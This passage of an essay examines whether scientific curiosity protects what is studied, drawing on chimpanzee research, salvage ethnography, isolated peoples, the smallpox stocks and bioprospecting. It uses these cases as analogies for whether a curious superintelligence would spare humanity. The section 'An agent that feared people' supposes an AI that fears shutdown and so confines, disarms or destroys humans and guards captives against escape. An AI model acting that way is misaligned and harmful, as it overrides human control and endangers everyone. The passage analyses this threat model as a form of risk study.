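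Hunting is one reason, and diseases that scientists did not introduce are another. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* (2011) estimates that one strain of Ebola, which circulates in other forest animals, killed about a third of the world's gorillas and a slightly smaller share of its chimpanzees in two decades. Scientists' interest in apes did not prevent these deaths.

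The third reason is that people want the land. In Ivory Coast, the world's largest producer of cocoa beans, McGraw and his colleagues found that farmers had converted 75 percent of the land in 23 protected areas to cocoa. The farmers got the income from the cocoa, while most of the knowledge lost with the forest would have gone to people elsewhere. A single AI in control of the Earth would experience both the gain and the loss, so it might weigh them more carefully, but it would also be free to decide that the land was worth more than the knowledge.

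Scientific interest, then, mainly protected a few well-studied chimpanzee communities and the forest close around them, partly because the scientists were visibly present. Even this limited protection has been hard to maintain, although it costs little. More than half of the stations in Eppley and colleagues' survey run on less than $50,000 a year, but half had less money than in 2019. About a quarter had been partly or completely closed since the pandemic began. This resembles Redwood Research's worry that an AI might never get around to acting on a very small priority.

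Musk could reasonably reply that people have long had the guns and tools to wipe out chimpanzees, and the species is still here. Protection has also grown as people have become richer and learned more. In the 20th century, laboratories took infants from the forest, and now American taxpayers support retired laboratory animals in a sanctuary. Field scientists discovered that they were spreading disease to chimpanzees and found ways to spread less of it. A superintelligence would be far richer and know far more than any human society, so it could protect people while giving up much less.

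The evidence from Africa complicates the part about wealth. In Tranquilli and colleagues' data, apes were less likely to survive in countries with a higher income per person, though in the main analysis this result was just short of statistical significance. A defender of Musk could answer that these countries were still poor, and that protection comes later, when people can afford it. Tranquilli and colleagues looked for such a curve in the relationship and found none, but few of the countries they studied were rich enough to test it well. Much of the money for ape conservation comes from wealthy countries far from the forests, whose citizens do not want to farm the land. An AI that was expanding its industry on Earth would differ from these donors, because it would have its own use for the land it protected.

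It is also unclear whether curiosity caused the progress Musk can point to. Laboratories gave up chimpanzees when there was less left to learn from them, and the animals went to a sanctuary because people cared what happened to them. Outside the parks, people sometimes have a different motive for sparing chimpanzees. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Indicate Mammalian Abundance Across Broad Spatial Scales* notes that some West African populations may persist rather well in small, isolated and unprotected forests where local people have a taboo against hunting them.

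## Peoples as objects of study

Unlike chimpanzees, people can tell a researcher whether they want to take part in a study, and some have made it very clear that they don't. For a long time, though, anthropologists studied peoples who were in no position to refuse, often while settlers from the anthropologists' own countries were taking those peoples' land.

### Recording cultures before they vanished

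In the late 19th and early 20th centuries, many scholars in Europe and North America expected Indigenous societies to disappear. They hurried to write down languages, stories and ceremonies, and to collect tools, songs and bones. The anthropologist Jacob Gruber later called this work salvage ethnography. He found that a British parliamentary committee had already recognized, in an 1837 report, that colonization was destroying languages and ways of life. In the United States, Franz Boas and his students did much of the recording.

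When the related term "salvage anthropology" appeared in the 1960s, it mostly referred to archaeologists searching a site before a new reservoir flooded it. Those archaeologists had no say over whether the dam was built. Most salvage ethnographers couldn't have stopped the settlers either, and museums paid them only to record cultures.

Their reasoning resembled the case for taking a specimen from a frog population that is about to die out. If nobody could save a society, scholars lost nothing by treating it as finished and recording all they could. But predictions that a society would die out were often wrong. In 1925 Alfred Kroeber, one of Boas's first students, described the Costanoan peoples around San Francisco Bay as extinct for all practical purposes. Their descendants were living there at the time. The descendants now call themselves Ohlone, and some of them say his verdict has hurt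 their efforts to win federal recognition. Officials who believed that a society would die out also had less reason to try to save it.

Salvage ethnographers usually asked old people about life before the settlers came, and paid less attention to how the same people were living at the time of the interviews. Their records are therefore weakest on how people go on to change, which is what Musk says a curious AI would want to see.

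### Minik

In the 1890s Boas worked at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. He asked the explorer Robert Peary to bring one person back from Greenland for the museum's staff to study over a winter. In 1897 Peary brought six Inughuit, the Inuit of Greenland's far northwest. They included a hunter called Qisuk and his son Minik, who was about seven.

The museum lodged them in its basement at first, and Kroeber, then a student, interviewed them about their culture. Within months, tuberculosis had killed four of the six, including Qisuk. One young man went home, and Minik stayed in New York with William Wallace, the museum's building superintendent, who adopted him.

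Museum staff held a funeral for Qisuk in the museum's grounds so that Minik could say goodbye to his father, but they buried a log wrapped in furs instead of the body. The museum added Qisuk's skeleton to its collection, and the anthropologist Aleš Hrdlička published a paper on Qisuk's brain. Minik learned the truth some years later and asked for the bones, but the museum never gave them to him. He died in the influenza pandemic of 1918, at about 28. In 1993 the museum sent the remains of Qisuk and the other three to Greenland for burial.

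Boas had lived among the Inuit of Baffin Island in the 1880s, so he knew that an anthropologist could learn much more by going to them. Bringing people to the museum was more convenient, though New York had no sea ice to hunt on and no community to observe. Nobody at the museum wanted the Inughuit to die, but once they had, the staff treated the bodies as specimens and gave more weight to owning a skeleton than to a son's wish to bury it. An agent that cared only about information would have done the same, and would have held the funeral only if it wanted to keep its subject calm.

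### Ishi

Ishi was the last known member of the Yahi, a people of northern California. During the 19th century, settlers killed most of the Yahi and many of the wider Yana people. A few survivors hid in the foothills for decades. In August 1911 Ishi, who was about 50, appeared alone and starving near the town of Oroville. Kroeber, by then a professor at the University of California, and his colleague Thomas Waterman brought him to the university's anthropology museum in San Francisco. He lived there until he died in 1916.

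Ishi, whose adopted name means "man" in Yana, worked as a caretaker and showed visitors how to make arrowheads. He also recorded songs and stories. In 1914 he went back to his homeland with the anthropologists and showed them how his people had lived there. The linguist Edward Sapir spent the summer of 1915 writing down Ishi's form of Yana, which nobody else could have taught him.

Ishi's hosts treated him well by the standards of the time. He had wages, friends and a doctor, and the anthropologists reported that he preferred the museum to a reservation. But living among the city's crowds exposed him to its diseases, and he died of tuberculosis. Waterman later blamed himself for letting Sapir work Ishi too hard.

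Kroeber was in New York when Ishi was dying. He knew the doctors might want an autopsy and wrote to forbid it. If anyone mentioned the interests of science, he wrote, "say for me that science can go to hell." His letter arrived after the doctors had removed the brain. Kroeber then sent it to Hrdlička, who was now at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. It stayed in storage there until 2000, when the Smithsonian returned it to the Redding Rancheria and the Pit River Tribe, whose members include Yana descendants. They buried it with Ishi's ashes.

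Kroeber had built his career on studying people like Ishi, but he objected to the autopsy out of friendship. Once it was too late to prevent the autopsy, he let another scientist have Ishi's brain.

Scientific interest did nothing to preserve the Yahi as a people, because only one of them, Ishi, was left by the time anthropologists could study them. He was a poor sample of a whole society because he had spent most of his life in hiding with a handful of relatives. In the 1990s the archaeologist Steven Shackley found that Ishi's arrowheads looked more like those of neighboring peoples than like older Yahi ones, so Ishi may have had mixed ancestry or learned the craft from someone who did. Researchers could have settled the question quickly if a Yahi village had survived.

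### What descendants did with the records

Defenders of salvage ethnography point out that many peoples who were predicted to die out survived and now use the records themselves. Since the 1990s, Native Californians whose languages have few or no speakers left have attended workshops in Berkeley, where they learn to use old field notes and recordings, many of them made by Kroeber and his students. Some have begun to speak their languages again. In the 1950s, Kroeber testified for California's Native peoples in a federal claims case, using his data to show which land their ancestors had occupied. The government eventually agreed to pay about $29 million, or 47 cents an acre.

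Some peoples organized the recording themselves. Between 1919 and 1923, the Māori leaders Āpirana Ngata and Te Rangihīroa encouraged and led expeditions from New Zealand's Dominion Museum to record Māori songs and oratory. Ngata had been revising a Māori dictionary, and he told the government that collecting words did little for a culture whose wisdom lay in how people spoke. He wanted to keep Māori culture going, so he had reason to care who would use the recordings.

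These benefits are real, and some of Kroeber's notes are irreplaceable. But the benefits came decades later, and only to peoples with living descendants who wanted them. Nobody in the 1910s had to keep the Yahi alive to make the records.

### Governments that forbid contact

Some peoples are still out of anthropologists' reach. They live in forests, mostly in the Amazon, and avoid outsiders, whom they know about from encounters, traces in the forest and older relatives' stories. Their neighbors and governments call them isolated or uncontacted. Until the 1980s Brazil regularly sent teams to contact them, usually for reasons that had little to do with science. Sydney Possuelo, a former government expert who later led the unit for isolated peoples, said that officials sent in the teams when people were in the way of a road, a ranch or a dam.

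Contact was often deadly. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, says in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Brazil had rules for looking after people once its teams had made contact, but *Uma política no «meio do caminho»*, a study of that policy, finds that the rules did not save them from massacres, epidemics and, in some cases, extermination.

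In 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a policy of no contact. According to Survival International, it did so because officials recognized that even well-prepared contact killed people. Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador have since adopted similar policies.

The rules behind these policies give two kinds of reasons, health and the right of a people to decide for itself. The statute of FUNAI, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, gives isolated groups the right to remain isolated with their territory intact. United Nations guidelines from 2012 base the duty to respect a people's isolation on its right to self-determination. Article 26 of the American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the Organization of American States adopted in 2016, gives isolated peoples the right "to live freely and in accordance with their cultures." It also directs governments to protect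 these peoples' lands, environment, cultures and lives.

None of these provisions gives scientific interest as a reason to protect anyone. FUNAI's statute lists research separately, as one of the agency's general tasks, with the stated purpose of preserving cultures and making assistance programs fit the people they serve. FUNAI's older rules treat scientists as visitors who need permission. *Portaria 942/N* (1985), an administrative order, requires a permit partly because officials must first check whether admitting strangers suits the people who live there. *Portaria 1570* (1986) requires researchers to report within 30 days after the permit expires, if possible with suggestions that could benefit the people they studied.

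The wish to preserve cultures is the closest these texts come to a scientific motive, since someone could want a culture to survive because it is interesting. The American Declaration, however, presents a culture as belonging to the people who live by it.

### North Sentinel and Great Nicobar

The best-known isolated people outside the Amazon live on North Sentinel, an island the size of Manhattan in India's Andaman Islands. In 1880 Maurice Portman, a British officer who photographed and measured Andaman islanders, carried off an elderly Sentinelese couple and four children. The couple fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents.

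From the 1960s to the late 1990s, Indian officials and anthropologists occasionally visited the Sentinelese with coconuts and other gifts. The Sentinelese sometimes took the gifts and often shot arrows. According to Survival International, a party that included a film crew left a doll and a pig on the shore in 1974. The islanders speared both and hit one of the filmmakers in the thigh.

India gave up the visits after many rejections and a campaign against them. It now watches the island from a distance under a policy of "eyes on, hands off," and a 1956 regulation bars outsiders from the territories of protected tribes without official permission. Officials have a strong reason to keep away, because the neighboring Great Andamanese fell from as many as 7,000 people before the British colonized the islands to about 50 today. India's 2004 policy for the Ang, another neighboring people, also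 promised "maximum autonomy" and minimal intervention.

The Shompen, hunter-gatherers on Great Nicobar, live under the same 1956 regulation, and most of them avoid outsiders too. But the Indian government wants to build a port, an airport, a city and a military base on their island. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) says the government gives the project high priority for strategic reasons. Thirty-nine genocide scholars warned the government in 2024 that the project could destroy the Shompen as a people. A 2015 government policy had advised against any major port project on the island.

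Both peoples would interest an anthropologist, so curiosity can't explain why the government treats them so differently. The value of the resources on their land explains it better. The Sentinelese have also defended their island much more fiercely, most recently in 2018, when they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed to convert them.

### The dispute over controlled contact

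Some anthropologists think leaving isolated peoples alone is a mistake. In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*, Robert Walker of the University of Missouri and Kim Hill of Arizona State University urged governments to make controlled contact instead.

*Protecting isolated tribes* argues that isolation is seldom complete. Loggers, miners, missionaries and neighboring villagers run into isolated groups anyway and pass on diseases, and no doctor is there when people fall ill. Under these conditions, the paper argues, small groups are not viable in the long term, whereas a government team that planned the encounter could bring medicine and stay. It recommends sustained, round-the-clock medical treatment and food, and Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* (2015) quotes its claim that "a well-designed contact can be quite safe."

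Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone* describes another assumption behind the proposal, that isolated people stay away mainly out of fear. Walker and Hill believed these people would choose contact if they knew that nobody would enslave or massacre them.

Survival International replied that the contacts Walker and Hill had cited as examples were in fact catastrophic and left many people dead. It also denied that isolated peoples were doomed, since more than a hundred such peoples still existed. Its 2025 report adds that well-prepared medical care had failed before, and cites Peruvian government research finding that a newly contacted people can need up to 150 years to stabilize its response to new diseases. Its main objection is that outsiders have no right to decide whether to make contact.

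*Isolated tribes* (2015), a letter to Science, argued that oil companies, loggers and governments would take over any program of controlled contact for their own ends, because they want access to these peoples' land. Like Walker and Hill, though, it described existing protection as far too weak.

The answer depends partly on the alternative. Planned contact brings a risk of epidemics for no clear gain if a government can keep intruders out. Where it can't, a bad encounter may come eventually, and a doctor on the spot could save lives. Brazil's policy partly allows for this, because health workers prepare for contact when it looks likely or when isolated people start it themselves. But powerful interests could exploit planned contact, and that risk is serious given how Brazil used its contact teams before 1987.

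Both sides argued about how to keep people alive and who should decide. Neither based its argument on what scientists might learn, although a newly contacted people would be a remarkable subject for an anthropologist.

### Isolated peoples in 2025 and 2026

Survival International counts at least 196 isolated peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. In 2000 it knew of about 70. The increase comes mainly from better evidence, much of it from Indigenous neighbors and government monitors. The largest group, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 people, and some groups have only a few survivors.

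Nearly all of these groups face some threat to their land, and many face several at once:

| Threat | Share of groups, by Survival International's count |
|---|---|
| Logging | Nearly 65% |
| Mining | More than 40% |
| Drug gangs | More than 30% |
| Agribusiness | More than 20% |
| Missionaries | More than 1 in 6 |

Survival International expects that almost half of uncontacted Indigenous groups could be gone within ten years unless governments and companies act. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he didn't have enough information to endorse the forecast, but he agreed that the situation was at a tipping point. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* reports critics' view that governments do so little because isolated people don't vote and others want the timber, minerals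 and oil on their land.

On November 16, 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people, in the Arariboia territory in northeastern Brazil. They asked for yams and took them back into the forest. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that Guajajara leaders were worried because some of the children and older people looked very thin. Sarah Shenker of Survival International said it was the first time in decades that these Awá had come so close to other people. Some observers suspect they came because they were hungry, but outsiders don't know for certain.

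Members of the group kept appearing in the following days (Rao, *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, 2026). FUNAI sent specialists and health workers. Brazil's Ministry of Indigenous Peoples repeated in a statement that it does not encourage contact and that the Awá should decide for themselves whether to have relations with outsiders (ABC News, *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety*, 2026).

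### When knowledge protects people

A government can't protect people if it doesn't know that they exist, so some kinds of study help. In Brazil, FUNAI can close an area to outsiders as soon as it has evidence that an isolated group may live there. Colombia has done no formal studies of 16 groups for which there is good evidence, and Survival International says they have no official protection as a result. People who want the land have a reason to deny that anyone lives on it. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, said that environmentalists had invented isolated peoples to stop oil drilling.

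The evidence that an isolated people exists can be quite thin. In 1998 Brazil recognized the Massaco territory solely for an isolated people whom no outsider had seen. Monitors had relied on signs such as footprints, abandoned shelters and hunting trails. Shenker thinks the pictures of the Awá could help prove that isolated peoples exist, but she told ABC News that she would rather have no pictures if that meant the Awá were living as they chose.

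Detailed knowledge of a people can also endanger them. In 2020 Brazil's government put a former missionary, Ricardo Lopes Dias, in charge of FUNAI's department for isolated peoples. This gave him access to all the agency's information on where those peoples lived, until campaigners had his appointment overturned. Missionaries seeking to reach the Zo'é, an Amazonian people, once tried to smuggle in a colleague disguised as a university researcher. Survival International keeps the exact locations of isolated groups out of its publications for reasons like these.

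So the protectors of isolated peoples want to know only enough to keep others out. A curious agent would want to know much more, because each of these peoples may speak a language that no outsider understands and know things about its forest that nobody has written down, and such peoples are rare and becoming rarer. The policies protect them by leaving almost all of that information uncollected.

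A patient agent might still accept such a policy for a while, since nobody can undo an epidemic or make a people forget what it has seen. An AI with good enough sensors could watch isolated people without giving them influenza. If it was curious about how they live undisturbed, it would have a reason to keep the loggers away, unless it had a better use for the forest.

The evidence from human history is less encouraging. Minik was taken from his home for scientific study, and scientific interest did nothing to stop the killing of Ishi's people. Outsiders who now keep away from isolated peoples mostly do so because they fear causing an epidemic, accept that these peoples have rights, or know that they have weapons. Indigenous neighbors do much of the work of keeping others out. In the Arariboia territory, Guajajara volunteers have shut down 70 illegal roads into the forest where the Awá live,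 and several Guajajara have died for opposing the loggers.

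## The last stocks of smallpox virus

The variola virus, which causes smallpox, could hurt almost anyone, including the people who keep it, whereas the Sentinelese can hurt only people who come to their island. The United States and Russia have kept the virus for more than forty years anyway, mainly, they say, because scientists still need it for research. Nobody in the dispute over these stocks argues that the virus has rights or deserves respect, so moral concern for it can't explain why it survives, though such concern partly explains what happened to the retired laboratory chimpanzees.

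### Postponing the destruction

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1978 a laboratory accident in Britain caused the final case. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The number of laboratories holding the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. One was at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow, and the Russian stock is now at Vector, a state research center near Novosibirsk.

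WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, set a new date of June 30, 1999. As that date approached, the Assembly let the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003), and in 2002 it extended the permission. In 2011, after another long argument, it reaffirmed that the laboratories should destroy the virus but set no date.

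According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee that oversees the research has advised by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus. The World Health Assembly endorsed this in its latest decision, in 2024, and will review the question in 2029, or sooner if necessary. At its November 2024 meeting, the most recent with a published report, the committee recommended more work on antiviral drugs and rapid tests, but wanted scientists to use as little live virus as possible in developing the tests.

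### The case for keeping the virus

At WHO's Executive Board in January 2024, the two governments that hold the virus argued for keeping it. According to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024), the American representative said that smallpox remained a threat because so few people are now immune. The representative added that the laboratories should destroy the virus only once the world could respond well to an outbreak and no longer needed the stocks to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. The Russian representative wanted scientists to use live virus to develop more antivirals that work in different ways.

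Developing drugs is the hardest of these needs to dismiss. The United States approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in July 2018. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in September 2018 most of the advisory committee still thought scientists needed live virus to develop antivirals, and that the committee particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently. Doctors have since given tecovirimat to people with mpox, a related disease, and in rare cases the virus became resistant during long treatment. A second drug would be useful if smallpox became resistant too.

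Studying the virus could also answer questions that have no immediate use. McFadden (2010), in *Killing a Killer*, points out that scientists don't know why smallpox was so lethal, or why the virus infects only people. Its genes encode many proteins that interfere with the human immune system, and McFadden expects that it has many more methods that scientists haven't discovered. Whether finding them will require live virus is disputed. No animal gets a disease quite like human smallpox, and nobody could ethically infect a person, so some questions might be unanswerable even with the stocks.

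Supporters can also point to a benefit that few people expected. The head of WHO's emergencies program told the board that when member states last discussed the stocks, in 2019, most people saw no threat in the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. WHO was under pressure to reduce or stop its work on them. Then mpox spread around the world. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases, according to WHO, and many countries used vaccines and drugs developed against smallpox. Keeping the research program going proved useful in a way that nobody could have specified beforehand, which is how quasi-option value is supposed to work.

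But Switzerland asked the board to discuss destroying the virus separately from mpox, because the two raise very different issues. The success of a smallpox vaccine against mpox is a reason to keep the virus only if scientists needed live virus to develop that vaccine or will need it for the next one. In 2018, most of the advisory committee thought scientists no longer needed live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved.

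### The case for destroying it

The 1978 accident shows what an escape could do, and people are less protected now than they were then. WHO's inspectors have repeatedly found both laboratories safe but keep recommending improvements. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that has long called for the stocks to be destroyed, concludes in *Smallpox eradication* that the two sites are "not free from risk."

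*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that scientists have largely completed the research WHO approved, and that the remaining issues are ethical and political. Terrorists or hostile states could cite the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own, so the two countries have "lost the moral high ground." Destroying the stocks would also make it clear that any later outbreak was deliberate.

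A discovery in June 2014 weakened that last point. Staff at an American facility found 16 forgotten, decades-old vials that were labeled as smallpox or appeared to contain it. Six held virus that could still infect people. If other freezers contain vials like these, an outbreak could start by accident even after both governments destroyed their known stocks. The find also shows how hard it is to confine something completely, since the vials had been outside the two authorized laboratories for three decades without anyone noticing.

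Critics also doubt that the research will ever end. In a 2012 statement, PHM complained that the advisory committee had let American researchers develop more diagnostic tests with live virus, although the committee had concluded that the existing tests were good enough. By 2018 the committee's members disagreed about whether tests still required live virus. In 2024 they recommended further work on the tests, with as little live virus as possible. New diseases and better technology can justify a change of mind, but a committee that reviews proposals every year will also keep seeing ones for which the virus would be useful.

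Some countries that run the risk don't get the benefits. Thailand told the board in 2024 that it still wanted the stocks destroyed. Until then, it said, developing countries should have new smallpox vaccines and treatments at low cost, paid for by the states that want to keep the virus. During the mpox outbreak, poor countries did not have the same vaccines, drugs and tests as rich ones.

### What the published genomes changed

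Scientists published the first genome sequence of the virus in 1993, and by 2010 almost 50 were available online. They can use these sequences to design tests, trace the virus's history and study individual genes, which reduces their need for the stock. According to slides by WHO, its research program for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing dozens more of the frozen strains, which would reduce the need further.

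The six forgotten vials are an example of a record replacing a sample. Scientists sequenced the virus in them and found three known strains and one unknown strain. Then they destroyed all the samples, including the unknown strain, in front of witnesses. They lost little scientific information because they had its sequence and the authorized laboratories still held live virus of other strains. A sequence alone can't show whether a drug stops the virus from spreading between cells, which is one reason the committee still wants live virus for work on antivirals.

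The sequences also make destruction less final, because people could in principle use them to recreate the virus. A group of experts advising WHO concluded in 2015 that the technology for doing this had increased the risk of smallpox returning. WHO prohibits any attempt to make live virus from DNA and limits how much of the virus's DNA other laboratories may hold, but it relies on governments to write these rules into law.

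Both sides can cite the possibility of recreating the virus from its genome. Supporters of destruction can argue that nothing irreplaceable would be lost, while opponents can argue that the danger would remain even if the stocks were destroyed, so the world will need good drugs either way. McFadden asked whether destroying the stocks would be a real victory or only a symbolic gesture that gave "an illusion of security." PHM replies that the risk of recreation would not exist if the laboratories had destroyed the virus in 1996, but by then the first genome had been public for three years.

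A simple calculation shows how the danger from other sources affects the decision. Keeping a few vials takes up almost nothing of value, so the keep-or-use rule reduces to a comparison between what the stock can teach and the harm it might do. Suppose the chance of an outbreak from the official stocks is q, and the chance of one from any other source is s. Suppose also that research on the stocks would reduce the harm from any outbreak by a share g. If an outbreak without this research would cost L, the expected losses are

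destroying the stocks: sL

keeping them: (s + q)(1 − g)L

Keeping them is better if

q < sg/(1 − g).

If the research would halve the harm from an outbreak, the laboratories should keep the virus as long as their stocks are less likely to cause one than all other sources combined. If it would reduce the harm by only 10 percent, the stocks must be less than a ninth as likely to cause an outbreak as those other sources, and at 1 percent, less than a ninety-ninth. The case for keeping the virus therefore weakens as the research succeeds, because each new drug leaves less for the next one to improve, but it strengthens as other people become more able to recreate the virus. If there were no other source, keeping the stocks for this purpose would only add danger.

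The formula leaves out what researchers could learn from the virus about mpox or the immune system, and it treats the benefits of research as immediate. Nobody has reliable figures for q or s. Two well-informed people could agree about the science and still disagree about keeping the stocks because one worries more about an accident in Atlanta and the other about an undisclosed laboratory.

### What the laboratories preserve

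Eradication ended the spread of smallpox from person to person, and laboratories now have only samples of the virus. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, explains that scientists call the frozen samples "live" because they would be infectious if thawed correctly. Epidemiologists could learn things from an outbreak that they can't learn from frozen samples, but neither side of the dispute wants the virus to circulate again.

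Scientists may use the live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratories at the two sites, and only with WHO's permission. In 2018 the committee assessed ten continuing projects. The Assembly allowed only research meant to benefit public health. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* describes this research as work on tests, antiviral drugs and a safer vaccine. A scientist who just wanted to know why the virus infects only humans would have trouble getting permission.

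These arrangements depend on the holders' cooperation. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the United States had completed its withdrawal from WHO on January 22, 2026. US senators warned in a letter that March, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), that leaving put Americans' safety at risk, partly because WHO governs the inspections of both smallpox laboratories. WHO's team still inspected the Atlanta laboratory from April 27 to May 1 and found nothing that required immediate correction, according to WHO (2026). The team had visited the Russian laboratory the previous November.

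### An agent that feared people

Suppose an AI found people informative but thought they might switch it off or build a rival. If it treated them as governments have treated smallpox, it would get rid of everyone living freely and keep a few people confined, inactive when it wasn't studying them. Turchin comes closest to this in his message to future AIs when he asks an AI with some reason to kill people to freeze their brains. The value of studying smallpox was enough to save a sample, but it gave nobody a reason to let the virus keep spreading.

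Even the sample might not last. Much of the research on the virus is valuable only because smallpox could return. Similarly, an AI might study captive people to learn how to defend itself against free ones, but it would lose that reason once no free people were left and nobody else could create any. It might still study people to learn about alien civilizations, much as scientists learned about mpox through smallpox research, but it would then have to consider whether its records could replace living people.

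People differ from the virus in several ways, some of which favor people. A frozen virus can start reproducing again years later, so a freezer preserves nearly everything that scientists want from it. Musk hopes that an AI would want to see what humanity does next. Such an AI would have to let people go on living, because a frozen society does nothing. It could still confine them, though that would require far more than a freezer.

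People also pose a different kind of danger from a virus, which harms its host by reproducing and cannot be negotiated with. People need tools and plans to threaten an AI, so it could take away their weapons and advanced computers and leave much of the rest of their lives alone, or make agreements with them and check that they complied. It could also become so powerful that they no longer threatened it. Vaccination once gave people similar safety from smallpox, but WHO now recommends preventive vaccination only for laboratory workers who handle viruses of this family. An AI would have no obvious reason to let its defenses lapse. But people can plan an escape, so an AI that did lock them up might guard them more closely than people guard the virus.

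Finally, the two governments that hold the virus don't trust each other. After eradication, the world learned that the Soviet military had secretly turned smallpox into a weapon, and McFadden describes how suspicion then divided politicians and scientists over the stocks. Neither government can be sure that destroying its own virus would leave the other without any. Several competing AIs might keep people for a similar reason, if each feared what another could learn from its captives. A single AI in control of the Earth would have no such rival, and no outside inspector to answer to if it decided to destroy the people it had kept.

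## Unexplored nature with a market price

The smallpox virus takes up freezer space that hardly anyone else wants, so governments have argued mainly about the danger of keeping it. A rainforest is much less dangerous, but farmers and loggers want the land. Drug companies search wild species for new medicines, a practice called bioprospecting, and in the 1990s economists asked whether those companies would pay enough to keep the forest wild. The amount they would pay to search a hectare is an information value in dollars, which can be compared with the price of the land.

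### The value of one more species

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated the most a company would pay to save one more species from extinction. In their model, a company is looking for one drug. It tests species one at a time, at a cost of c each, until it finds one that yields the drug, which is worth R. Every species has the same probability p of yielding it. Testing an extra species therefore gains the company pR − c on average. But the company needs that species only if all N others have failed, so having it available is worth

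(pR − c)(1 − p)ᴺ.

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures behind the result. A drug is worth $450 million, a test costs $3,600, and each of 250,000 plant species has a 12 in a million chance (p) of yielding the drug. Testing one more species gains $1,800 on average, but the test is needed only if every other species has failed. The chance of that is 5 percent, so the extra species is worth about $90 per search. Companies start about ten searches a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent income is worth ten times its yearly amount, so the species is worth about $9,400 over all future searches.

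Simpson and colleagues chose the value of p that makes this figure as high as possible. The formula gives the following results for other values:

| Chance that a species yields the drug | Value of all species, per search | Value of one more species, per search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | $0 | $0 |
| 12 in a million | $143 million | $90 |
| 20 in a million | $268 million | $36 |
| 40 in a million | $360 million | $0.65 |

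When a test has an 8 in a million chance of success, it costs as much as it earns on average. As that chance rises, the whole collection of species becomes more valuable, but each species becomes easier to replace. For example, someone looking for caffeine can find it in both coffee and tea.

Western Ecuador, the richest region in the study, had almost nine plant species that grow nowhere else for every 1,000 hectares. Losing one hectare would eliminate far fewer species than that average suggests, because most of its species also grow on neighboring hectares. Biologists often assume that the number of species grows with the fourth root of the area. If so, losing one hectare eliminates only a quarter of the average, or about 0.002 species. At $9,400 per species, that hectare is worth $21.

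With the same figures, all plant species together are worth about $15 billion as a source of drugs. The two results are consistent because a farmer in Ecuador decides about only one hectare, and clearing it leaves almost all of the $15 billion intact. But if every farmer reasons the same way, the whole forest can disappear.

An AI in control of the whole Earth could avoid that mistake by recalculating the value of the remaining species as others vanished, since each would become more valuable. It might still preserve little land. If the fourth-root rule held for habitat worldwide, 2.6 percent of the land would support 40 percent of the species, which by the formula would retain about 74 percent of the value of the whole collection. The rule ignores whether small populations can survive for long, so 2.6 percent would probably support fewer species than that, but a small part of the land could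 still hold most of the information value.

### Knowing where to look

Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that companies don't search at random. Companies know, for example, that plants in forests full of insects tend to produce defensive chemicals, and that some traditional remedies work. They will pay extra for a species or a place that looks promising based on such knowledge.

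Suppose a company is looking for a drug to treat an illness. It can test as many ordinary species as it likes, at $1,000 per test, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding the drug. On average it will spend $1 million before it succeeds. It then hears of a plant that healers use for the illness, and estimates the plant's chance at 1 in 10. Testing the plant first costs $1,000 and has a 10 percent chance of saving $1 million, so access to the plant is worth $99,000. That figure would be the same for a more valuable drug, because the company will eventually find the drug with or without the plant. But if tests cost only $100 each, access would be worth only $9,900.

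A superintelligence would know better than any company where to look, which makes the best places more valuable. But it could probably also test species using very few resources, and then it would lose little by searching elsewhere.

Rausser and Small applied their model to 18 regions with many unique plants and got a value of about $9,000 per hectare for western Ecuador, enough to compete with many other uses of land. They warned that their figures were illustrative, not rigorous estimates. Many readers still took the result as a sign that drug companies could pay for conservation.

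Costello and Ward tested whether prior knowledge explained the difference between $21 and $9,177, Rausser and Small's figure for western Ecuador. They reran that calculation with the sites in random order, and the value fell only to $8,836. Searching the worst sites first still gave $8,455. In the calculation, companies fail to find the drug 63 percent of the time even after testing every site, so a site is valuable mainly because it might be the only one with the drug, no matter when it is tested.

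Almost all of the difference came from other assumptions:

| Rausser and Small's assumption, compared with the earlier study | Effect on the value of a hectare |
|---|---|
| Only species in the 18 regions count, so each has fewer substitutes | 12.5 times higher |
| Species increase in proportion to area | 4 times higher |
| Companies run more searches | 2.5 times higher |
| Tests are cheaper | 2.5 times higher |
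| A small error in the computer code for discounting | 1.1 times higher |
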